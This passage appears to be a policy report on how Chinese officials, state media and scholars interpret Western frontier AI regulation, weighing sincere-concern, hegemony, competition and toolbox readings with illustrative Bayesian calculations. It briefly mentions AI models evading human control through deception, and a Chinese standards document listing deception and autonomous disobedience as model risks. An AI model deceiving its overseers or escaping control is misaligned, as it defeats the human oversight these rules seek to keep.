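# How Chinese officials, state media and scholars read Western frontier AI rules

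## The Western rules, the possible readings, and who speaks in China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government and the state of California have all written rules for the companies that build such models, and Chinese ministries, newspapers, think tanks and law faculties have tracked them. Some of the interest is practical, since a Chinese company that offers a model in Europe has to obey European law. Chinese readers may also ask whether a Western government wants these rules because it fears what the models could do, wants other countries to live under its standards, or wants to protect its own lead in technology. Their answer matters for any attempt at joint limits, because China is the key competitor of the United States in advanced AI and both countries have good reason to suspect each other's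 intentions, according to Sheehan (2024) in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*.

### The rules, and where they stood in December 2026

The EU AI Act covers far more than frontier models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, bans nine practices, including social scoring, and classes uses such as CV-sorting software as high-risk. A separate chapter requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers outside the EU have the same duties if they sell into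 its market.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn, as 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July, postpones many of the high-risk rules, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law firm Heuking (2026) notes that it leaves the provisions on general-purpose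 models unchanged.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on AI, on 30 October 2023. Its text, The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, widely applicable model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Examples of these tasks are helping non-experts who want chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write testing guidelines for such models, and required developers of the largest ones to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

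The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST to do the testing work. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page presents as a "pro-innovation, pro-science" body. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the center had no permanent leader, had a budget of $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research. The administration had also asked the center's officials to report informally to the White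 House. A month before the AP report, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed news of a plan to move three of its senior officials there.

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols and build in a full shutdown capability before training a covered model. It also provided for yearly outside audits and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% after that. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a pared-down successor. The law has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before deploying such a model, report critical safety incidents within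 15 days, and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a yearly framework for managing catastrophic risk, such as a model's contribution to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation.

The Trump administration then moved against state AI laws. Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes Biden's approach as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and US dominance as the aim. Taft's *Executive Order 14365* stresses that the order overturns no state law. The order directs federal agencies to challenge certain state laws, attach conditions to federal funding and propose legislation that would override state law. It was still in force in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm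 Pillsbury reported that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were still legislating in June 2026.

The newest federal rule is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may, but need not, give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details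 under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it disclosed neither the document nor the start date. It had still not published the text by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

### Four ways to read a rule

Chinese commentary on these texts can interpret their drafters' motives in three ways, or take no view of them. On the sincere-concern reading, a rule exists because its drafters fear the harms it names. Chinese writers who read a law this way tend to describe the danger in their own voice, with terms such as "loss of control" (失控), and to treat Chinese and foreign regulators as facing the same problem. They often go on to propose cooperation. Such writers can quote Order 14110's passage on models that deceive their overseers, or the list of catastrophes in SB 53.

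In the hegemony reading, a rule is meant to make other countries follow its author's standards or to keep them out of rule-making. Its recognizable terms include "discourse power" (话语权), a standard concept in Chinese policy writing that means the ability to set the terms and rules others use, and "bloc formation" (阵营化), the division of AI governance into rival groups of states. Another common marker is the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules abroad because firms and governments adapt to the EU's large market. A writer can describe this effect without making an accusation, so it indicates a hegemony reading only when the writer adds that Brussels wants the effect and legislates for it. Writers can support that claim with the European Commission's own page, which says the Act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

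On a competition reading, a government writes, weakens or withdraws a rule to gain or protect a lead in technology or industry. Signs of this reading are discussing the rule alongside export controls on chips, subsidies and investment figures, or explaining its timing by how well that government's companies are doing. This reading accounts for deregulation, which the hegemony reading explains poorly. When Trump revoked Order 14110, he left no federal safety standard for other countries to follow, so the revocation looks much more like an attempt to compete than an attempt to impose a standard.

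Another reading, the toolbox reading, treats a foreign rule as a set of legal techniques to copy or avoid, and never raises motive. Its markers are article numbers, computing thresholds, comparisons of penalties, and a last section with "lessons" (启示) or "borrowing" (借鉴) in its title. The Yicai report by 高 on EU enforcement is an example, since it lists powers and deadlines and gives compliance advice. Silence about motive should not count as evidence that a writer thinks the rule is sincere. The writer may think the motive is obvious, too delicate to discuss, or beside the point for a lawyer.

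A single Chinese text can combine several of these readings, partly because the Western documents express several motives. Order 14110 cites both substantial risks and the need for the United States to lead, and it includes a promise to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page includes testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also includes assessing "adversary" systems, resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Chinese authors can therefore quote the list accurately whether they choose the safety testing or the aim of dominance.

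The order of June 2026 is an even harder case. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, contains separate assessments by Ferren and Nguyen. Ferren writes that the administration wanted to keep its deregulatory posture while it faced new cyber risks from models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that its members had not agreed on how to compete with China. If Ferren is right, there is no single answer to what "Washington" meant, and a Chinese article that reads the testing provisions as sincere concern and the rest as competition may be accurate. It therefore makes more sense to classify passages than whole texts, and to ask which reading the author's conclusion rests on.

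### What a law can tell a rival

A government's sincerity matters to its rival because it changes the sensible response. Matching the government's restraint may protect both countries if both fear the same accident, but it is a mistake if the government only wants its rival to slow down. The rival has to infer the motive from what the government does. A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows how far a law helps the rival do this.

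Suppose a Chinese analyst starts with a 40% belief that some foreign government is sincere about frontier risk. The government then passes a safety law. The analyst thinks that sincere governments pass such a law with probability 0.6 and insincere ones with probability 0.5, since it looks good and costs little. By Bayes' rule the new belief is

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.54 ≈ 44%.

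The analyst has learned almost nothing from the law. If insincere governments instead pass it with probability 0.1, because it would hurt their own industry and they get nothing in return, the sum becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06), and belief rises to 80%. The starting belief and the behaviour of sincere governments are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how unlikely an insincere government is to pass the law. International relations scholars call such an act a costly signal, because it reveals intentions by doing harm that a government without those intentions would be unlikely to accept.

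The same calculation can also make a safety law count as evidence against sincerity. An analyst who already leans to the hegemony reading may think that governments seeking influence are the most likely to pass such laws, and put that probability at 0.9. The estimated probability that the government is sincere then falls from 40% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.54), or about 31%. Two competent readers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from one statute without either making an error in logic, because they disagree about what an insincere government would do, and the statute can't resolve that disagreement.

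SB 53 appears to cost developers little, since its largest fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the big developers it singles out. SB 1047 would have cost them more, and its veto denied outside observers the stronger signal. The EU's fines are much larger, but a signal has to burden the sender, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the companies the Commission had questioned about safety incidents by November 2026 were OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. A suspicious reader can say that Europe finds it easy to be strict with foreign companies, though the Act also binds European developers, and that burden is real. Ferren recounts that an earlier draft of the June 2026 order had a 90-day review window, and that the administration withdrew the draft over worries about competitiveness with China. The final version has a 30-day window, and participation is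 voluntary. This gives a reader in Beijing very clear evidence that the administration weighed the disadvantages of caution and found them too great, at least for a 90-day review.

The arithmetic is too simple in allowing only sincere and insincere governments, when most have mixed motives. It also treats "the government" as one actor over time. Biden signed Order 14110 and Trump revoked it, so the revocation is better evidence of whether a US commitment will outlast an election than of whether Biden meant it. Whether the commitment lasts may also matter more to a foreign government.

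Western analysts apply the same costly-signal test to China. Beijing signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, but Sheehan declined to treat the signature as proof of concern about those risks. The declaration placed no new requirements on China, and Chinese officials had another reason to attend, since they had repeatedly said they worried that others would shut them out of international governance. Sheehan thought the creation of a Chinese counterpart to the foreign safety institutes would be a stronger signal.

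### Who speaks, and with what authority

Chinese sources differ in rank, and a phrase carries more weight when a higher-ranking source uses it. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms, including a demand that AI always remain under human control. Sheehan treats the document as soft law from a single ministry, not as proof of what the leadership thought. In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules, which used nearly the same words and so gave the phrase the top leadership's endorsement.

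Xi's speeches and the Communist Party's formal decisions carry the most authority. One such decision is the blueprint from the Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting of top party leaders held about once every five years. Ministries come next, and the type of document matters as much as which ministry issued it. A regulation from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, binds companies, but a set of ethical norms does not. A Foreign Ministry statement gives the official position towards another government, but it is written for a foreign audience and may reveal little about officials' private assessments.

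Party newspapers explain and extend what the leadership has decided. The *People's Daily* is the official paper of the party's Central Committee, so an opinion piece there has more standing than one elsewhere. Even at this level, though, messages can differ. After the plenum, an official explainer discussed AI's risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations in broad terms but did not explicitly mention frontier dangers. A follow-up piece in the *People's Daily* called for "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan saw the two together as a mixed picture.

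Ministry think tanks rank lower but are close to the people who draft policy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for instance, works under the industry ministry, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations has ties to the Ministry of State Security. Work they publish under their own names doesn't commit any ministry to a position, but it does show which arguments ministry researchers consider respectable.

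University scholars are the largest group, and their influence varies the most. Sheehan finds that senior academics in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers because they fill the government's advisory bodies, while business leaders are less eager or less able to shape public debate. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, has led a study session on AI for the Politburo. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University holds a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Their views reach policymakers in a way that a junior law lecturer's article does not. These senior scholars also disagree with one another. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao described human-level general AI as a distant possibility, while Yao argued that research should urgently shift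 towards safety. An individual scholar's article is therefore good evidence of what one can think and print in China, but only weak evidence of what the government believes.

Censorship affects this evidence unevenly. An author in China risks little by accusing Washington of hegemony, but more by citing a US law as proof that Beijing neglects a danger. Hostile readings are therefore probably more common in print than in private, though outsiders cannot measure by how much. A published reading that Western rules reflect sincere concern deserves some extra weight, for the same reason a costly law does. It deserves less extra weight in months when Beijing is seeking talks with the West, because a friendly reading then also follows the official line.

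Career incentives probably do more to favour the toolbox reading. Chinese universities reward policy advice that officials take up, and a legal scholar can advise the drafters of a future Chinese AI law on which parts of the EU Act to borrow. Those drafters have less use for speculation about Brussels's motives. Scholars of international relations have the opposite incentive, because they study rivalry between states. So if law journals rarely discuss motive and international relations journals discuss it constantly, some of the difference comes from the kind of work expected in each field.

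Official Chinese documents often have a separate English version, which can differ in force from the Chinese. In its English text of the plenum decision, the party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The Chinese term, *jianguan* (监管), is the ordinary word for what a regulator does, and "oversight" softens it. Anyone comparing what Chinese sources tell foreigners with what they tell each other has to read the Chinese, and should be cautious about basing an argument on the wording of an English release.

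The hardest word to interpret is *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety", meaning protection from accidents, and "security", meaning protection from adversaries. For years Chinese leaders called for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. The "*anquan* evaluations" in China's early algorithm rules were meant to prevent politically sensitive content and other harms to citizens' rights. In the plenum decision, by contrast, the AI clause comes after food and drug safety and biosafety, in a passage on disaster prevention, and Sheehan concludes that *anquan* refers there to large-scale threats to the public. Readers can tell which meaning is intended only from the context, and where the context is unclear, Sheehan writes "safety/security".

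The ambiguity of *anquan* also affects Western rules when they are translated. The title of Order 14110 includes both "safe" and "secure"; Chinese versions commonly translate the first as *anquan* and the second as "reliable" (可靠). A US programme to prevent accidents can therefore sound in Chinese like a programme against enemies, and a reader inclined to the competition or hegemony reading can take it that way without distorting the text. The ambiguity also had odd results when two institutes were renamed in 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, which many in the West took as a shift of priorities, but its Chinese name stayed the same. The US institute became CAISI and lost the word *anquan* from its Chinese name, although it went on testing models for cyber and biological risks.

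## Official statements and state media

Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 twelve days later, and the European Parliament approved the final text of the AI Act the following March. The Initiative therefore can't be an assessment of either final text, but Chinese officials still cite it when reporters ask them about AI rivalry.

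### What the leadership opposes

Two consecutive sentences in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, touch on other governments' motives. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", and it also opposes barriers and supply-chain disruption through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Neither sentence names a law or a country. The English text does not use the word "hegemony", although the complaint about exclusive groups is close to the reading of Western AI rules as hegemony.

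Both complaints concern access to technology, not the safety duties that Western laws put on developers. On those duties, China's position in the Initiative is close to the Western one. China asks for testing based on levels of risk, tiered management, and AI that people can review, trace and control. The EU Act also sorts systems by risk, and Order 14110 relied on testing. Another clause of the Initiative requires AI suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty and strictly obey their laws. The EU asks the same of Chinese companies that sell models in Europe, so an official who condemned the Act's reach would be contradicting a text that Xi introduced.

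On the day of Xi's speech, the ministry summarized the Initiative for reporters in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It kept the sentence on exclusive groups and dropped the one on monopolies and coercion. That choice fits Sheehan's observation that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international governance. Britain was due to host its AI Safety Summit two weeks later.

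Neither complaint reappears in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released at Shanghai's World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. The nearest thing among its thirteen points is a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Safety comes tenth, with proposals for risk assessment, information sharing and emergency response, and the twelfth point suggests platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Three days earlier, Trump had published his own AI Action Plan, a programme to secure American dominance. Beijing's language became softer that week, which suggests that its drafting does not simply follow its opinion of Washington. The intended audience probably explains the softer language. The ministry presents the plan as a product of the conference, to which China had invited representatives of more than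 40 countries and international organisations, and a quarrel with Washington would have made the plan harder for them to endorse.

Xi gave the conference's keynote himself on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asks governments to keep AI under human control through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the next sentence, he asks them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" (泛化国家安全概念) in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He does not mention any foreign AI rules, and he mentions the United States once, as the place where scholars first proposed the concept of artificial intelligence seventy years earlier.

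An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) mentioned Xi's remark about overstretching alongside American-led restrictions that have kept advanced technology from China. The Foreign Ministry's past usage supports reading the remark as a reference to such restrictions. In 2023, its spokespeople used nearly the same phrase to criticize US limits on investment in China and a Canadian ban on the Chinese app WeChat, both of which worked against Chinese companies. The US order of June 2026, which has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as frontier models, might also qualify as overstretching, but Xi gave no examples.

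Near the end of the speech, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Arcesati writes in *Forum*, a set of expert comments published by Stanford's DigiChina project, that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi had raised the danger in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies generally. Chinese diplomats had used the idea for longer. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the ambassador Zhang Jun telling the UN Security Council in July 2023 that regulation must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He spoke three months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, so Beijing's concern did not come from that order.

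Arcesati hesitates to equate Xi's phrase with what AI safety researchers call misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In an essay published in the party's leading theory journal the day before the speech, human control had a still broader meaning, the preservation of human judgement and power. But Arcesati sees Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险) as one hint that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. MIRI records that a September 2026 document from TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of models. This is also hard to reconcile with a purely political interpretation.

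Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a different explanation in the same forum. In her account, decision makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, China needs to engage with fears that other countries share if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

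Even if Xi sincerely fears runaway AI, he could still think that Washington uses that fear as a pretext, so the fear alone would not show how he reads Western rules. Two neighbouring sentences of his speech, on human control and on overstretched security, are compatible with his holding both views. The English version of the speech also differs slightly in balance from the Chinese. In Chinese, Xi says that China gives development and *anquan* equal weight (发展和安全并重). In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", with no mention of giving development equal weight.

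### What the Foreign Ministry answers

Two executive orders that Biden signed in 2023 are useful to compare because the president and the legal instrument were the same. The August order restricted American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. China's foreign ministry responded by noon on 10 August, a few hours after the signing, with *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on President Biden’s Signing of Executive Order* (2023). The ministry plainly read the order as competition with China, saying its "real aim" was to deprive China of its right to develop and "selfishly pursue US supremacy". Chinese diplomats also made a formal protest.

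Order 14110 followed on 30 October. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript of the next day's briefing, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on October 31, 2023* (2023), contains no question or comment about the order. Wang's sharpest comment on technology was about Canada's new ban on WeChat on government-issued mobile devices, which he called a "typical move of overstretching the concept of national security".

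The European Parliament's vote on the AI Act on 13 March 2024 also drew no questions at Wang's *Regular Press Conference on March 14, 2024*. Reporters asked three times about TikTok, because the US House of Representatives had voted to make its Chinese owner sell the app. Wang spoke of "robbers' logic" and said the case let the world see whether American rules serve everyone or only America.

Trump signed his frontier-model order on 2 June 2026, and no one mentioned it at the next three briefings. At Mao Ning's *Regular Press Conference on June 3, 2026*, a reporter raised European plans for new rules on chips, cloud computing and AI, which were meant to cut the EU's dependence on American and Asian technology. Mao urged the EU to refrain from protectionism. The transcript of the *Regular Press Conference on June 4, 2026* does not mention AI. At the *Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*,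 the state broadcaster CCTV asked about the AI contest between China and the United States and the danger of confrontation between blocs. Mao answered that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry" and promoted the upcoming Shanghai conference.

A spokesperson was once asked directly about an American AI policy. At Guo Jiakun's *Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025*, a reporter from Agence France-Presse (AFP) asked about Trump's AI Action Plan and described it as an attempt to cement US dominance and stay ahead of China. Guo replied that countries should share the benefits of AI and should not emphasize "confrontation and competition". He objected to rivalry in general and did not attribute it to Trump.

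Guo was much blunter in April 2026, when Washington accused China over the intellectual property of AI laboratories. He called the claims "utterly groundless" and told the United States to stop its technological coercion, according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). That month, the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) also sent the European Commission formal comments on the Industrial Accelerator Act, a bill, expressing "grave concerns" about its limits on foreign investment and its preference for European-made goods in public purchasing. Zhang (2026), in *China voices concerns over 'discriminatory' EU draft laws*, reports that China's mission to the EU also called a press briefing on that bill and on a revision of the Cybersecurity Act.

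In all of these cases, officials protested a foreign measure or accusation that threatened to harm China, for example by reducing investment, closing a market or damaging its reputation. A duty on American laboratories to report their safety tests does China no such harm. Officials seem to attribute motives mainly when they protest, so their silence about the motives for such a duty may only mean that they had nothing to protest.

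The briefings are limited as evidence because reporters choose most of the subjects, and a foreign correspondent in Beijing has little reason to ask about a law for OpenAI. The ministry also publishes the transcripts itself, so an exchange it left out would leave no trace. CCTV's question of 5 June is more telling than the others because it came from a state outlet and concerned AI rivalry, three days after Trump signed the order. It gave the spokesperson an easy opening to comment on the order, but she did not.

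### State media on the same dates

Chinese newspapers had more to say about the rules than the diplomats did. Global Times, a tabloid known for its nationalist line, published the news report *Biden signs executive order on AI regulation* (2023) the day after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. In its opening paragraph, unnamed "Chinese observers" call the rules narrow-minded and warn that they could turn AI into a political tool in technological competition. The named experts are milder. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences reads the White House's phrase about countering "adversaries' military use of AI" as a sign of American concerns. He contrasts the American vow to keep leading in innovation with Chinese rules, which he says stress benefits to people and the prevention of risks. Liu Gang, an economist at Nankai University, considers both countries' rules only general guidance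 and wants laws to restrain the users of AI as well, a view much closer to the toolbox reading.

The article's interpretation of the order in terms of competition therefore comes more from the newspaper than from the sources it names. The reporter also mentions US export controls on chips, which Order 14110 did not create. The article quotes the line about adversaries but leaves out the order's promise to promote safety principles with competitors.

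Coverage of the EU Act has a different tone. Xinhua's *EU lawmakers approve landmark AI Act* (2024) reports the vote, 523 to 46 with 49 abstentions, and quotes Commissioner Thierry Breton's claim that Europe is now "a global standard-setter in AI". The article treats the quote as ordinary news, though it could have been used to argue that the EU is seeking hegemony. Two days later, the state television channel CGTN ran a signed commentary, *EU artificial intelligence act global first, far-reaching impact* (Se, 2024), which emphasized the law's novelty and reach in its headline.

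*EU's law on artificial intelligence could herald a 'Brussels effect'*, an opinion piece published by China Daily at the end of March 2024, attributes the AI Act to the EU's long-standing strictness and to the need to keep high-risk AI from infringing people's basic rights. It treats these concerns as sincere. It also says the rules may spread through a "Brussels effect", without accusing anyone.

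Li (2024), in *Brussels heralds chain reaction of legislation on artificial intelligence*, wrote for the same paper after EU governments gave the law final approval in May. Li says the law aims for safe, trustworthy AI and respect for fundamental rights, but the wording is very close to the EU Council's own press release, so the passage is weak evidence of what Li thinks. The analysis that follows is more original. Li argues that the fines deter large multinationals most because they are a share of worldwide turnover, and that most of these companies are American. Li adds that Washington might then pass its own AI law to protect its companies' interests in Europe, and that other countries can borrow from the Act and adapt it to their circumstances. Li does not conclude that Brussels intended the fines to weigh most on American companies, although a writer looking for a European industrial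 strategy could easily have done so.

When the Act entered into force in August 2024, CGTN (2024) introduced it in two neutral sentences, then interviewed the jurist Zhang Linghan about China's own regulation. *EU sets ball rolling on regulating AI* (Zhang, 2024), a *China Daily* commentary by Zhang Zhouxiang, is the friendliest of these pieces. It welcomes the Act as a precedent for controlling AI and predicts that it will push the world towards stricter rules and lower risk. Zhang Zhouxiang also wrote the 2026 report from Brussels on China's objections to "discriminatory" EU bills. The commentary describes European regulation as prudent while the later report relays charges of discrimination, and the difference lay in which laws threatened Chinese business.

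Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries" at Davos the next day, but the passage that MIRI quotes does not mention the revocation. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to control their citizens. Global Times reported Guo Jiakun's reply that China takes AI safety and security seriously and helps developing countries build capacity. If Beijing had thought the US safety order sincere, Guo could easily have retorted that Washington had already revoked it, but the repeal would have changed little if Beijing had seen the order as a move in a race.

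State media came closest to raising the June 2026 order at that week's briefings with CCTV's question about blocs and rivalry. Academics were quicker to analyse the order's text. Fudan University's *The Boundaries of “Voluntary”* (2026) describes the order as a policy compromise and, like Ferren, notes that an earlier draft had a longer review period, which had worried parts of the technology industry.

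| Event | Outlet | Genre | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, October 2023 | Global Times | News report with experts | Competition |
| EU Parliament vote, March 2024 | Xinhua | News report | None |
| EU Parliament vote, March 2024 | China Daily | Opinion piece | Sincere concern |
| Final EU approval, May 2024 | Li, *China Daily* | Signed commentary | Mostly toolbox |
| EU Act in force, August 2024 | CGTN | Introduction to an interview | None |
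| EU Act in force, August 2024 | Zhang, *China Daily* | Signed commentary | Sincere concern |
| Order 14110 revoked, January 2025 | Global Times, February | Report of a spokesperson's reply | None of the revocation |
| US order, June 2026 | CCTV | Question to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Rivalry and blocs, order unnamed |

The difference in tone may reflect state media's trust in Brussels and distrust of Washington, but it may also reflect which outlet published each article. The hostile article on the American order appeared in the *Global Times*, and the friendly ones on the European law appeared in *China Daily*, which writes for foreign readers in a more diplomatic register. The American order also gives more obvious grounds for suspicion, since the White House itself spoke of adversaries. Separating these causes would require comparing both papers' coverage of both measures,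 coded by people who did not know which paper they were reading. The eight texts are evidence that state media could print these readings, but not a reliable basis for estimating how common they were.

The accusation appears in a news report, while the signed commentaries are mild, even though their writers have more freedom to judge.

All eight texts are in English, and Chinese writers may be franker with Chinese readers. The *People's Daily* and *Guangming Daily* address officials and intellectuals at home, and their views on the EU may differ from those in *China Daily*. A Chinese-language text of July 2026 gives some reason for caution about generalising from the English ones. Shanghai International Studies University's *欧盟人工智能监管体制研究报告* (2026) is a guide to EU regulation for companies expanding abroad, published through a service platform of the Shanghai city government. According to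 its summary, the EU wants to deepen its role as a "rule-maker" (规则制定者), limit the expansion of AI giants through tools such as privacy protection and antitrust law, consolidate its "digital sovereignty" (数字主权), and spread European values for AI beyond its borders.

The report interprets the EU's rules mainly as a bid for hegemony and secondarily as a competitive move, but without indignation. The university even grants the EU some credibility as a global legislator. The report's practical aim is to help companies prepare by explaining what the regulator wants. It is a single report, written by academics two years after the *China Daily* pieces, so it doesn't prove that the English editions hide a harsher domestic view. It does show that a text for Chinese managers on a city government's platform can attribute strategic motives to the EU.

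### What official silence can mean

Silence about a law can have several explanations, and some of them can be tested. Ignorance is the easiest to exclude, because the Commission presented developments on the AI Act to the Chinese side at an EU–China digital dialogue, according to EU Reporter. The Chinese state as a whole is also unlikely to be completely indifferent, since a city government is distributing a guide to the rules. The Foreign Ministry could still be indifferent, because its job does not include model testing.

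Approval would explain why China asks for similar techniques in its own Initiative. But the ministry praises foreign decisions that it likes. At the October 2023 briefing, Wang welcomed Fiji's withdrawal from a joint statement about China. At the July 2025 briefing, Guo commended South Africa for its treatment of Taiwan's office there and said an international court's opinion on climate change had "positive significance". All three comments answered reporters' questions, and two concerned China's core political interests, so the comparison with an AI law is loose. Still, the examples suggest that if the ministry warmly approved, it would sometimes have said so in a statement.

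A calculation like the one for costly signals shows how much all this is worth. Suppose an analyst gives 25% each to four possible attitudes in Beijing towards a foreign AI law: indifference, suspicion that officials prefer to keep quiet, approval, and a belief that the law directly harms China. The cases above make silence very likely under indifference (say 0.95) and under quiet suspicion (0.9), a little less likely under approval (0.7), and unlikely under direct harm (0.2). These numbers are illustrative. They add up to 2.75, and dividing each by that sum gives the new probabilities:

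- indifference: 0.95 / 2.75 ≈ 35%
- quiet suspicion: 0.9 / 2.75 ≈ 33%
- approval: 0.7 / 2.75 ≈ 25%
- direct harm: 0.2 / 2.75 ≈ 7%

The silence is therefore strong evidence that Beijing does not see the law as harmful to China. It does little to distinguish between the other three possibilities, and it makes approval neither more nor less likely than before.

Officials who were suspicious would have good reasons to keep quiet. China's own rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and Global Times reported that eleven Chinese models had been approved for public release by the end of that month. A government that approves models before release would find it hard to call a foreign testing requirement a plot. In the Initiative, China also called on countries to respect each other's differences in policy. And a diplomat who attacked the AI Act would lose goodwill in Brussels that Beijing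 might prefer to keep for disputes over investment and trade.

Guo's answer of July 2025 is the best evidence that such caution exists. The subject was an American plan for staying ahead of China, so indifference can't explain his answer, and approval is hardly credible. Somebody in the ministry surely had an opinion of Trump's motives, but Guo chose not to give it, even though the question already presented the plan as competition. The transcript doesn't show what that opinion was or whether officials elsewhere in the government shared it. The harsh statements don't show what officials believed either. The ministry's diplomats may have believed their charge in August 2023 that Biden wanted supremacy, or they may have made it only because a protest required it, since they would have published the same words in either case.

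## Legal scholarship on the EU AI Act

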